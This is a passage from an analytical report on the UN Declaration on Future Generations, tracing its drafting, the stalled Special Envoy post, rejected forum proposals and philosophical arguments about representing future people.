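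Some changes added to the text rather than weakening it. In August the drafters added the right to development, which developing countries had long wanted UN documents to mention. The first revision introduced a mention of past tragedies, and the second added a promise to remedy them. Between March and September the number of guiding principles rose from seven to ten, and the number of commitments from ten to thirteen. A delegation can often get its concern added to a list because others lose little by accepting it, but a strong claim that applies to everyone, such as a guarantee of climate justice, is much harder to keep.

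Surasky concluded that the main obstacles were old disputes that had little to do with future generations. His list of contested paragraphs supports this. Delegations objected to wording on gender, families, reparations, medicines and migration, and even to a paragraph that only reaffirmed the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international law. He recorded no objection to the definition of future generations, which may mean that governments agreed on it or that they saw nothing at stake.

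The process also gave outsiders little influence over these choices. The UN promised that it would be open and inclusive, and invited written proposals before the first draft. But Surasky (2024), in *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1*, reported that people were calling the talks on the Pact and its annexes the least participatory and transparent of any UN conference in 30 years.

### Leaving later generations free to choose

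Governments might instead keep as many possibilities open as they can and let later generations decide what to value. Brown Weiss developed the best-known legal version of this idea in the 1980s. She treats each generation as both a beneficiary entitled to use the planet and a trustee who must look after it for others.

To work out what a trustee owes, she borrows a device from the philosopher John Rawls and imagines a generation that does not know where in history it will live. Such a generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation did. She derives three principles from this:

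- Conservation of options: each generation keeps up the diversity of natural and cultural resources.
- Conservation of quality: it leaves the planet no worse off on balance, so that damage in one area requires improvement in another.
- Conservation of access: it uses resources fairly and does not leave later people to pay an extraordinarily high price for something essential.

In *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, Brown Weiss says that sound principles should not require people to predict what later generations will value. She mentions that people burned off natural gas from helium-bearing deposits before anyone had recognised its worth. They could have avoided that mistake without a theory of what their grandchildren would want, simply by allowing for the possibility that their grandchildren would find a use for the gas.

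UN member states had already endorsed something similar. Article 1 of UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) makes present generations responsible for safeguarding the "needs and interests" of present and future ones. Article 2, headed "Freedom of choice", adds that future generations should be free to choose their own political, economic and social systems and able to preserve their cultural and religious diversity. The 2024 declaration repeats the phrase "needs and interests" but contains nothing like Article 2. Its zero draft had a weaker version, a promise not to compromise "the ability of future generations to meet their needs". In the first revision, the drafters replaced this with a promise of "a more prosperous foundation".

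If later people are to choose for themselves, discussing humanity's ultimate aims at a UN forum now may seem pointless, or even presumptuous. This is a good argument for most natural resources, because governments can protect an aquifer without first settling the purpose of human life. It also suits anyone who distrusts governments with questions of value, since governments would have only a modest role.

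It is hard to apply when one option excludes another. A dam gives later generations electricity but deprives them of a wild river. Brown Weiss expressly rejects preserving everything as inconsistent with economic development. She accepts losses in one place if there are gains elsewhere, and says that people need a framework for balancing the two. But whether cheap electricity makes up for a lost river is a question of value, and the generation that decides on the dam cannot leave that question to its successors.

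Even the freedom in UNESCO's Article 2 applies only "with due regard to human rights". The states that adopted it did not leave later generations free to bring back slavery, for example. Few people would object to this limit, but it is a value judgement that present people have made on behalf of everyone who comes later.

A further difficulty is that present people influence what their successors will want. In the 2024 Declaration, states promise to encourage critical thinking so that future citizens will be "agents of positive change". All education shapes values to some degree, and critical thinking at least helps people to question what they have learned. Heritable gene editing could shape values much more. If its ancestors had chosen its temperament, a generation might have little real freedom even if it inherited an intact natural environment.

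Conserving options therefore postpones much of the deliberation that Ord and MacAskill want, but does not make it unnecessary. Governments do not have to agree on what an ideal future would contain, but they do have to decide which options matter most when they cannot keep them all, which limits should bind later generations, and who may take an irreversible step. Brown Weiss expects people to inherit the duties of a trustee at birth, so each generation will face such decisions. A forum limited to these questions would have a smaller and more urgent task than the long reflection, and one better suited to governments.

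### The dispute over speaking of future generations

Some international lawyers think that governments should not appeal to future generations at all. Humphreys (2022), in *Against future generations*, examines how people invoke future generations in debates about climate change, including when they talk about sacrifice and legacy or discount future costs. He argues that these appeals blur important boundaries and let people neglect "concrete urgent existing responsibilities" to those alive today while appearing to accept duties towards an abstract future.

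Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, reply that the discussion is broader than Humphreys suggests. They draw on Indigenous law and environmental court cases, and they think the idea has "emancipatory power" because it could help reshape international law around justice across time. They also want frontline communities to take part, so that the discussion stays connected to people's experience. The European Journal of International Law (2023) published their reply alongside another by Peter Lawrence, and Humphreys answered both in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

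Humphreys's objections apply less to the Declaration than one might expect. Most of its commitments concern present poverty, discrimination and ill health, so states did not use future generations as an excuse to neglect people alive today. Countries with claims against one another also made sure that the text kept the passage on past tragedies and the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries should do more about climate change. The Declaration therefore does not treat humanity as a single generation with equal duties.

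His warning applies more strongly to a forum on values over thousands of years. A government that had failed to cut its emissions or pay what it had promised to poorer countries might prefer to discuss the distant future instead, and those countries would have reason to suspect this. Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues suggest a partial remedy, because people already living with the damage would quickly notice such an evasion.

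In *No Future for Future Generations*, Jones (2025) argues that international environmental law counts only some humans among future generations and leaves out other living things entirely. The Declaration partly meets this criticism by naming Indigenous peoples, disabled people and the most vulnerable countries, but it does little for other species. Its phrase about people who will "inherit this planet" treats the Earth as property that humans pass down. A principle about living "in harmony with nature" suggests a less human-centred view, but states do not say whether harmony is good for nature's sake or only for ours.

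The extent of existing legal duties to future generations is also uncertain. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, considers present generations legally bound to take the interests of future ones into account. But the International Court of Justice said little about future generations in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, finds this surprising because the General Assembly had explicitly asked about obligations to both present and future generations.

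### Implementation and the 2028 meeting

After the summit, Jamaica and the Netherlands convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations, an informal coalition of states that presses others to implement the Declaration. Within the UN, the Secretary-General's office is responsible for setting up a network of focal points, officials in each agency who promote long-term thinking there. The office planned the network's first meeting for early 2026, but later that year Tilbury still described the network as "incoming".

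Jamaica, Kenya and the Netherlands also hosted a series of dialogues in 2025 with the School of International Futures, a non-profit that promotes foresight. *One Year in Practice* (Arakkal, West and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions on UN80, on the African Union's plan for the continent up to 2063, and on debt and development finance. Participants discussed how the Declaration could help with problems already on the UN's agenda. In the African session they came close to discussing values when they noted that many societies have ideas of good ancestry, but they concluded that such ideas "can be leveraged to promote long-term policymaking". They had already settled on the policy and were looking for ways to win support for it, so the exercise was closer to advocacy than to deliberation.

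The School wants the public to help shape the futures they desire, which would require people to discuss what they value. So far it has had limited success in spreading the message. When it asked 32 experts from its own network how well implementation had begun, only two saw strong progress, and eight saw no meaningful progress yet. These experts supported the Declaration, so a wider sample would probably have been less positive.

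The European Commission's strategy of 4 March 2026 is more concrete and has three parts. The first, on policymaking, commits the Commission to using foresight and involving the people affected by long-term decisions. It also makes the "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people, part of the EU's regular rules for preparing laws. The second part covers education, jobs, housing and health care, and includes inheritance tax as one influence on how parents pass advantage to their children. The third covers differences between thriving cities and declining regions.

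These measures deal mainly with how to share familiar goods such as homes, jobs and wealth fairly between age groups. Europeans disagree about what fairness requires, so the strategy may start arguments about values, especially over inheritance. But it will help today's young adults soonest, and it assumes that later Europeans will want much the same things. The Commission will report on the strategy's progress in early 2028, before the UN's plenary meeting.

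The final text gives that meeting a limited task. States will review the implementation of the Declaration and "provide updates on the actions taken". One option in the zero draft was a recurring event at which states would "reaffirm and update the responsibility of present generations", which could have let them reconsider every few years what they owed to the future and why. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will write the report that states discuss at the meeting.

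The meeting is also supposed to be "inclusive", but states did not define the word. It could mean that young people, scholars and religious groups take part in the discussion, or only that they may attend while ministers read statements. When states negotiate the programme, governments that want a debate about values could ask for a session on the responsibility itself. Other delegations could reply that the Assembly called the meeting to check on promises, and the wording would support them.

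## The proposed Special Envoy for Future Generations

In the Declaration's last action, states took note of a proposal for a senior UN official who would work only on future generations. Guterres had proposed this in *Our Common Agenda* in 2021. Governments had been turning down similar ideas for almost thirty years.

### From guardian to envoy

Malta made the first of these proposals before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, when it suggested that states appoint a guardian to represent future generations in international bodies, especially the UN. The guardian would have argued their case, pointed out the long-term effects of proposed decisions and suggested alternatives, but governments would still have made the decisions. The summit did not take up the idea.

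The idea came back in early 2012 in the first draft of the outcome text for the follow-up conference, Rio+20. Under that draft, states would have agreed to consider creating an ombudsperson or High Commissioner for Future Generations. By June negotiators had cut this to an invitation for the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to write a report. His 2013 report described what several countries had tried at home and offered states four options: a high commissioner, a special envoy, a regular place on the agenda of the high-level political forum, and better coordination between UN agencies. States did not create a high commissioner or a special envoy.

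A high commissioner and an envoy differ mainly in where their authority comes from. The General Assembly creates the UN's high commissioner posts and elects or approves the people who fill them, whereas the Secretary-General can choose an envoy himself. In 2021, Guterres proposed an envoy, whose office he could in principle set up without a vote but which a successor or a budget committee could also drop more easily.

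His 2023 policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations*, developed the plan. The Ecologist's *Envoy for future generations* lists the tasks the UN had in mind: represent and advocate for future generations, raise awareness of how decisions affect them, help others work together on the subject, and report to the General Assembly every year. The new job would be much broader than that of the existing youth envoy, who spoke for young people already alive.

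Guterres expected governments to hold the debate, with the Envoy supplying material for it. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* quotes his description of a commission of member states that could provide "a locus for debate" and receive the Envoy's assessments. States never created this commission.

### A post without a mandate

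In the Declaration, states described the Envoy's task as supporting the document's implementation, a narrower role than Guterres had proposed. UN Geneva (2024) said that the Envoy would press for better long-term thinking across the UN and share the findings of the UN Futures Lab, which works on foresight.

Although states had only taken note of the post, Guterres went ahead. On 7 October 2024, Guy Ryder, his Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced at a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would establish it. Tilbury quotes Ryder as promising an appointment "in the coming weeks". Campaigners were delighted. In *UN Representative Guy Ryder announces in Hamburg*, the World Federalist Movement took the announcement as a sign that Guterres was confident of global support. A month later, the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) discussed possible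 candidates, although no official shortlist had appeared.

Guterres first asked for about $8.5 million to carry out the Pact in 2025. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) shows that he split this between the Pact's main text and the Compact, with nothing for the Declaration. IISD reported that states approved $2.9 million.

The Secretary-General requested funding for the Envoy's office separately, in the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (28 May 2025). He asked for $1,062,800 to cover five posts, travel and contracts. Three of the posts would have moved from voluntary funding to the regular budget: an Under-Secretary-General, a mid-level professional and an administrative assistant. The other two, both professional, were new. Because the UN normally budgets new posts at half cost in their first year, the office would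 have cost somewhat more in later years.

The Envoy would have had a very small staff but high standing as an Under-Secretary-General, the rank of the officials who run the UN's main departments. The 2025 regular budget had only 40 posts at that rank outside political missions. By comparison, the UN Youth Office began in 2023 with 16 regular posts under an official one rank lower. The whole funding request for the Envoy was about 0.03% of the proposed budget.

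The same budget also shows how weak the Envoy's legal footing was. UN budgets use the heading "new and expanded mandates" for money for tasks that states have newly assigned. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had $341,000 under that heading, with the Pact as its authority. Guterres put the Envoy under "other changes" instead, and his foreword described the money as an investment in strategic foresight.

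A budgetary committee of member states rejected the proposed Special Envoy post in June 2025, and by October the post had disappeared from the proposed 2026 budget, according to Adam Day in United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. Day does not name the committee, but it may have been the Committee for Programme and Coordination, which was reviewing the 2026 plans in June. A draft report from the United Nations (2025) records that Russia had reservations about carrying out the Pact and asked that committee to note them.

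The United Nations' online tracker of progress on the Declaration lists one milestone for the Envoy as completed, because officials had prepared the terms of reference and budget proposals by July 2025 "for consideration when relevant". It lists the appointment itself as "temporarily on hold", pending further decisions by member states. Tilbury found the same wording there in August 2026, and Guterres had still not named an Envoy by early December.

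States have funded an envoy during the same financial crisis. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, with 44 states abstaining, that asked for a special envoy to combat Islamophobia. This envoy was also delayed. United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Urge Swift Funding Approval to Launch Special Envoy Mandate* reports that Pakistan complained a year later that the office was still not operating. The Assembly's budget committee then approved $774,200 for the work in 2025, according to United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concludes Resumed Session amidst Concerns Over Working Methods, Meagre Results*. Guterres gave the role to Miguel Ángel Moratinos, who already led the UN Alliance of Civilizations.

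The two requests were of similar size. A resolution supported one of them, and some governments wanted it enough to complain about delay. The other relied on a phrase that committed states to nothing, so every state could accept it.

### What the terms of reference would allow

In September 2025, the School of International Futures organised an open letter to revive the appointment. The letter, *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, lists three functions from the envoy's terms of reference. All three concern the Declaration, and none is to represent future generations.

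| Function | What the Envoy might do | Meetings it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Support states in applying the Declaration, especially its provisions on implementation | Advise governments on foresight and on testing policies for long-term effects | Officials comparing methods |
| Engage in intergovernmental processes to connect the Declaration with critical global issues | Brief negotiators and propose wording on future generations | Discussions of a subject that states are already negotiating |
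| Support the UN system in putting the Declaration into practice | Help agencies to plan further ahead | Staff from different agencies sharing plans |

The first function is mostly advice. A government that wants to know how a dam will affect people in 2100 could ask the Envoy which countries have good ways of finding out. The Blavatnik School of Government (2024) at Oxford argued that countries have developed many tools for serving future generations, but every government needs more support to use them. Such support, however, assumes that officials know what they are trying to protect.

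If a state asked for help with the Declaration's open-ended commitment to dialogue between cultures and religions, a determined Envoy could reasonably use this function to organise a meeting on what different traditions think is worth preserving. Other states could object that the terms emphasise implementation.

The second function gives the Envoy more freedom. An Envoy with access to the 2027 talks on what should follow the Sustainable Development Goals could hold a side event on what the current goals leave out. Negotiators would have to see its subject as part of their work. They would probably accept a session on what today's governments owe to later ones, but a session on whether human nature should stay as it is would be much harder to connect to any current negotiation.

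The third is coordination within the UN. The Envoy would deal with officials who have their own mandates and could not change their agencies' purpose even if a discussion persuaded them to.

None of the three forbids the Envoy from convening meetings. UN officials routinely do so without specific permission, and an invitation from an Under-Secretary-General has some influence. But the terms do not instruct the Envoy to ask what is worth valuing, and with four staff the Envoy would have little time for anything that states had not requested. The United Nations describes the post's purpose as helping states to "safeguard the needs and interests of future generations", so an Envoy who followed that description closely would be an adviser and advocate.

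### The Wales We Want

The campaign for the Envoy drew heavily on Welsh experience. Jane Davidson, who proposed Wales's 2015 law on future generations, signed SOIF's letter, as did both commissioners who have served under the law.

In 2014 Peter Davies, the Welsh Government's Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, led a national conversation called The Wales We Want, which asked people what kind of country they hoped to leave to their children and grandchildren. More than 6,000 people took part, roughly one in 500, many in local discussions run by volunteers. They spoke about climate change, children's early years, local communities, inequality, and Welsh culture and language. At the time, ministers were preparing the bill that became the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which set seven goals for public bodies, including a thriving Welsh language.

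The goal on language concerns a long-term value. Most people in Wales do not speak Welsh, and a person can be healthy and prosperous without it. Anyone who wants the country to keep the language alive for centuries must think it matters for some reason other than health or prosperity, and people can disagree about that. A UN list of needs and interests would probably not include such a goal.

Much of the rest was less controversial. Few people would tell a commissioner that they wanted their grandchildren to inherit a worse climate or have a poor start in life. People who volunteer to take part are also likely to care about the subject already. The organisers collected themes that many participants shared, which helped in drafting a bill but did less to preserve participants' disagreements.

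Davies had no statutory powers, so a UN Envoy might not need an explicit power to convene. But Davies had a government that wanted the conversation and a bill that its results could influence. The Envoy would have neither unless a group of states sponsored the discussion and agreed beforehand to use its results. The closest equivalent to the Welsh bill would be the preparation of the goals that replace the SDGs.

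The law also created a permanent Future Generations Commissioner, whose duties include acting as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. This role is close to what Malta wanted in 1992. The commissioner can advise public bodies and review their work. Those bodies must take account of goals that the law sets, and the most open discussion took place before those goals existed.

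### Speaking for people whose values are unknown

Future people cannot choose an envoy, instruct one or dismiss one who misrepresents them. This matters if, as the political theorist Hanna Pitkin held in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), representing people means acting in their interests in a way that responds to them. A lawyer for a small child also works without proper instructions, but the child exists and may one day complain, while people living in 2300 cannot tell today's UN that its Envoy misrepresented them.

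The philosopher Martin Golding argued in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972) that we can have duties to promote other people's good only if their idea of a good life is close enough to ours for us to know what to want for them. The more distant a generation is, the less we know about how it will live, and the less likely we are to have such a duty to it. If he is right, an envoy might be able to speak for people in 2100 but probably not for people 10,000 years from now, whom Ord and MacAskill mostly have in mind.

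Another difficulty is that, as Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so that after a century or two different people exist than would have existed otherwise. An envoy who argued for one energy policy over another would also be helping to decide whom the envoy represented. A policy on schooling or heritable gene editing could also change what those people cared about. The envoy could not then choose between policies by asking what future people will value, because the answer would depend on the choice.

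In the 1970s, the political philosopher Brian Barry gave the best-known reply to doubts like Golding's. He conceded that we do not know our remote descendants' tastes, but thought it unlikely that they would want skin cancer, eroded soil or flooded coasts. His argument is convincing and covers most of what an envoy would say at a climate conference, but it does not help with questions on which reasonable people already disagree, such as the value of wilderness or of a minority language.

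In 2010, Dennis Thompson proposed that present citizens act as trustees of later citizens' ability to govern themselves. Such a trustee can oppose a decision because it would take control away from later people, and doesn't need to guess how they would use that control. Like Brown Weiss's conservation of options, the idea is weak when two options exclude each other.

Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, which may accept or reject it. On this view, the Envoy would be one of many speakers offering rival accounts of what future generations might care about, and listeners could compare their reasons. A single official voice would be dangerous because governments might quote the Envoy as though future people had spoken.

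Some evidence suggests that a group behaves differently when one of its members speaks for later people. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, a Japanese economist who also signed SOIF's letter, published an experiment with Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues in 2017. Groups of three chose between two ways of sharing out money, one of which left less for the groups after them. When one member was assigned to represent those later groups, 60% of groups chose the option that left more for them, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

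That is a large effect from a simple change, but the representative's job was easy in the laboratory because everyone knew that the later groups would want money. The experiment shows that a spokesperson can make people more generous towards successors whose wishes are obvious. It provides little evidence about how a spokesperson should represent people when nobody knows what they will want.

These arguments count much more against an envoy who announces what future people value than against one who convenes discussions about it. To organise a good discussion, the Envoy would need only to find people who disagree about what later generations might care about, let them argue, and record their reasons. But the terms of reference favour the announcing role, since they call for support for a text whose values states have already chosen.

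### The case for the post and the case against

In an October 2025 article, Day thinks an Envoy could rescue the UN's reform process from short-term thinking. He complains that governments began with the savings they needed, and that nobody had offered them a picture of what the UN should become. He would instead start by asking which kind of organisation could best deal with the largest risks to humanity "for generations to come".

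He also thinks the Envoy could help states decide which of the UN's thousands of mandates to keep. Cutting human rights work or disaster preparation may save money this year but cost far more later. An Envoy could give states a set of principles and assessments of how each cut would affect later generations. Day mentions that Wales, the Netherlands and the International Monetary Fund already use tools of this kind. He also suggests that the Envoy could act as an ombudsperson for small countries and young people, who had little influence on the reforms.

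This is a good argument for a better-run UN, but much of it concerns people alive today, and all of it concerns how to reach goals that states have already accepted. Day's opening question, about which risks are largest, comes closest to deliberation on values, because to answer it people must decide what they would most hate to lose. But he offers the question as a way to unite states behind reform, and there would be little room in such a discussion for a participant who thought the UN was protecting the wrong things.

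Day admits that an Envoy could not raise governments' ambitions or directly influence the budget talks, and that member states were sceptical. In March 2026, without an Envoy, states adopted a resolution on UN mandates in which they agreed that mandates should take into account "the needs and interests of future generations". Day had wanted a principle like this to guide the reforms. Nobody has the job of checking whether states follow it, so his case for an Envoy still partly holds.

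The objections to the post are mainly practical:

- The UN is cutting staff, and a new Under-Secretary-General is hard to defend to people who are losing their jobs. PassBlue (2025), a news site that covers the UN, published a list of possible savings that included consolidating special envoys.
- Other people already do much of the work. The UN has its Futures Lab and the planned network of focal points, and interested states have the Group of Friends.
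- The Declaration has had effects without an Envoy. SOIF reports action in more than 100 countries in the first year. A later account, SOIF's *HLPF DFG Dialogue July 2026 Summary of Discussions* (2026), describes how the Declaration encouraged young people in Rivers State, Nigeria, to call for legislation.

SOIF uses the same activity to argue that a growing movement needs a central coordinator. That may be true, but the examples make the Envoy look less essential than the campaign suggests. Even friendly governments have been restrained about the Envoy. The foreword to the handbook by Arakkal and colleagues only notes "ongoing interest" in an appointment.

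Campaigners say philanthropists would cover the cost. In September 2025 more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals backed their call for an Envoy, and SOIF says that money for the post exists. Private funding would suit an adviser on foresight fairly well. It would be more awkward for an Envoy who convened a discussion of ultimate values. Some of the people most interested in the far future are wealthy and have strong opinions about it, and governments would ask what views the donors held and whether they had influenced who was invited.

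### Who could appoint an Envoy now

Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General appoints the UN's staff, following rules that the General Assembly sets. The Declaration does not forbid an appointment, so Guterres could still name an Envoy before he leaves office on 31 December 2026, as long as he did not need money from the regular budget. Even if donors paid for it, a post of this rank would normally require the agreement of the Assembly's budget advisers. Guterres has chosen to wait for member states, and an Envoy appointed in his last weeks would have to work for a successor who might not want one.

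Nobody yet knows who the successor will be. The Security Council recommends a candidate, whom the General Assembly then appoints. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains. On 30 November the Council held its tenth straw poll, an informal ballot in which members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported the results for the four leading candidates out of eight.

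| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had enough support but faced two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh faced only one, down from three on 20 November, but was one vote short. By 4 December the Council had still not agreed, and the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might have to make contingency plans. Some diplomats thought a current under-secretary-general could run the UN as a caretaker while the search went on, perhaps with new candidates.

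A caretaker would have little reason to create a senior post that states had declined to fund. An elected Secretary-General would have more freedom, and the report due for the 2028 meeting would be a natural occasion to revive the idea. The cheapest way to fill the role would be to add it to an existing official's job, as Guterres did with the envoy on Islamophobia. That would remove the need for a separate salary, but the official would have even less time for anything beyond the three functions.

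The General Assembly could also ask for an Envoy in a resolution. This is the slowest route, because supporters would have to negotiate a text and find the money, but it would give the Envoy the mandate that the Declaration did not. It is also the only route in which states would write the job description themselves. If they asked the Envoy to hold public discussions on what present generations should try to preserve, and why, that would do more for deliberation than filling the post on its current terms.

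## The forum for future generations that was not created

Unlike an envoy, a forum would bring people together to discuss future generations. In 2021 Guterres proposed reviving a dormant UN body, the Trusteeship Council, as such a forum. After governments resisted, he suggested a new commission under the General Assembly instead. Scholars also drew up designs, one far more ambitious than his. Early drafts of the Declaration included an annual forum, but it was gone by July 2024.

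### A new use for the Trusteeship Council

The Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's six principal organs, was set up in 1945 to oversee the government of trust territories, which were not yet self-governing. The last of them, Palau, became independent in 1994, and the Council stopped work.

Others had suggested a new role for the Trusteeship Council before Guterres. In 1995, Malta proposed that it become guardian of the global commons, the places and resources that no country owns, for present and future generations (Caney, 2022, *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations*). Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, put forward a similar idea two years later.

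In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres asked states to consider making the Council "a deliberative forum to act on behalf of succeeding generations". It would advise on the global commons, on public goods that countries can only provide together, and on global risks. He wanted businesses, scholars and campaigners to take part as well as governments, but did not list its members.

States would have had to amend the UN Charter first, because it sets the Council's membership and powers. The members are the countries that administer trust territories, the five permanent members of the Security Council, and enough elected states to balance the administering ones. With no trust territories left, only the permanent five remain. The Council examines reports from administering countries, hears petitions and arranges visits. A General Assembly resolution cannot override any of these provisions. An amendment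 needs the votes of two-thirds of the UN's members, which is now 129 states. The same number, including all five permanent members, must then ratify it.

States last completed an amendment to the UN Charter in 1973. At a summit in 2005 they agreed that they should delete the chapter on the Trusteeship Council because the Council had no work left, but they still have not done so. Giving the Council a new purpose would be harder than abolishing it.

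The idea was never carried out. Guterres conceded in the UN's *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023) that it "did not find favour among Member States". Several delegations, which he did not name, had expressed reservations during consultations in early 2022.

The political scientist Thomas Hale saw promise in the plan in *‘Our Common Agenda’*, an article he wrote when Guterres's report came out. He pointed out that trustee bodies such as central banks and pension funds can, under certain conditions, pursue long-term results because they have some protection from short-term pressure. The comparison works for a council that manages known risks, but less well for one that asks what the future should contain. Politicians tolerate an independent central bank largely because they have already told it what to aim for, usually low inflation, and can judge it by the result.

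Caney doubts that the Council would have changed much. He asks what would motivate its members to care about later generations, and what they could do if they did. Advice helps a government that wants to plan ahead, but a country committed to extracting its coal or oil can ignore it. Yet giving the Council stronger powers would lead more states to oppose its creation. This is a serious problem for a body meant to change climate policy, but a body for deliberation needs less power. Weakness might even help it, because delegates can explore ideas more freely when nothing they say binds their governments.

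### The commission and the Oxford forum

Guterres's second plan was a commission on future generations, which the Assembly could create without amending the Charter. The commission would report to the Assembly and make no decisions itself. Governments would use it to discuss how to put the Declaration's principles into practice, compare what had worked in their own countries, and consider the Envoy's assessments of how decisions affect future generations. Others would also take part, especially children and young people, but also national commissioners, companies, local authorities and campaigners. Guterres did not say how many states would have seats or how they would reach conclusions.

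He was willing to consider less, such as an informal meeting or a regular item on an existing body's agenda. But he warned that anything short of a standing forum risked more "strong rhetoric not backed by any practical means of implementation".

The first function on Guterres's list begins with the word "deliberating", but the subject is how to apply principles that states would already have adopted. He also told governments that there is "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and taking future needs into account. That is reassuring for poor countries and largely true of preparing for pandemics, but it is not true of building a dam on the last wild river. If there were never a trade-off, the commission would have had little to discuss except methods.

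His plan could have taken the commission further because he also wanted the Declaration to recognise future generations' freedom of choice, as UNESCO had in 1997. To apply that principle, governments would have had to work out which present decisions take choices away from later people, and which of those choices matter most. States left the principle out of the Declaration, so a commission limited to the adopted text would have had less reason to consider these questions.

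Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva (2024), in *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations*, a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, gave a forum three jobs:

- Peer learning: countries would share their approaches, and experts would brief them on emerging risks and powerful new technologies.
- Review: governments would report regularly on what they had done to carry out the Declaration.
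- Collective action: members could issue statements or send recommendations to the Assembly and other UN bodies, though decisions would stay with specialised bodies such as the World Health Organization.

The first two are exchanges of good practice. One of their models is the International Competition Network, where competition authorities learn from one another but don't debate whether competition is good.

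The third job is more open, because Hale and colleagues wanted the forum to focus on subjects that fall under several existing bodies or under none. Heritable gene editing might qualify, since it involves health, human rights and trade. But they expected members to develop "strategies and data" for protecting future people's needs and interests, and a discussion of which parts of human nature are worth keeping would have fit that description only loosely.

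The proposed forum could have been a renewed Trusteeship Council, a body under the Assembly, a separate council or an informal group of interested states, and it might have started small and become more official over time. Another proposed option was to give the high-level political forum, which oversees the SDGs until 2030, a longer-term task for future generations. That option is still open because governments have yet to decide what follows the SDGs.

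### How the forum left the Declaration

Guy Ryder presented the commission to member states in 2023 as one of three proposals, along with the Declaration and the Envoy. According to the UN's *Declaration On Future Generations Summary of Dialogues* (2023), he described the commission as a body under the Assembly that would oversee how states carried out the Declaration.

The UN's zero draft of March 2024 contained a version of the forum. In paragraph 36, states would "establish a facilitative, inclusive annual forum or high-level meeting on future generations". Every five years, the forum would review the Declaration to "reaffirm and update" what present generations owed to later ones, "creating a living compact between past, present, and future". The draft gave it no set task for the other four years, which left room for almost any subject. But the forum was only one of four options joined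 by "and/or", alongside the Envoy, an item on the Assembly's agenda and an annual report from the Secretary-General.

The wording was the same in the UN's first revision, which the two ambassadors leading the talks sent out on 31 May. Delegations went through that text on 10 and 14 June, according to the ambassadors' letter (UN, 2024). Between the two sessions, the speaker in the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *Feedback on the Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) asked for a guarantee that the forum would meet every year, and for states to reaffirm their commitment every two years instead of every five.

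The second revision, which the UN issued on 2 July, no longer included the annual forum or the living compact. A high-level meeting every five years remained as an option, but with a narrower purpose. Governments would review "the implementation of this Declaration" and report on their actions, rather than update their responsibility to future generations. The ambassadors arranged to present this text on 8 July in the Trusteeship Council Chamber.

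Even supporters of strong follow-up accepted the change. In the *EU Statement*, published by its diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU backed both the Envoy and "the revised proposal" for a meeting every five years. About five weeks later, the UN's third revision reduced this to a single meeting in the 2028–29 session, which states later adopted.

The drafts do not show which governments opposed the forum. Surasky names the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several developing countries among those that broke the silence procedure in August, but the forum had been removed from the text six weeks earlier. The paragraph on follow-up is also absent from Surasky's lists of disputed and amended paragraphs. The removal most likely resulted from the June readings, and no delegation seems to have cared enough about the forum to hold up the Declaration for it.

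Discussion of the idea continued for a while after the summit. A month later, the British mission to the UN and the Stimson Center held two roundtables in New York. At the second, 29 people from UN agencies and civil society discussed how existing good practice could support "a potential UN envoy and high-level forum" (Stimson Center, 2024). States now have the 2028 meeting and the Group of Friends, which resembles the informal group that Hale and colleagues listed as one possible form for their forum. Tilbury considers the network around the UN Futures Lab a natural home for much of the work, but the network's purpose is to teach foresight.

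### Gardiner's constitutional convention

The American philosopher Stephen Gardiner made a much larger proposal in *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014). He thinks present institutions fail future people by their basic design, because they let each generation take benefits and leave the burdens to its successors. He calls this the "tyranny of the contemporary".

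Gardiner's *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (2022) explains the problem with a simple model. Generations follow one another without overlapping, and each cares only about its own time. Each can take a modest benefit that severely harms every later generation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every generation does so, gaining 1 and imposing a loss of 3 on each successor. The first generation ends at 1, and the second gains 1 but loses 3, so it ends at −2. Generation *n* ends at 1 − 3(*n* − 1), so the losses keep growing although no generation behaves worse than the one before.

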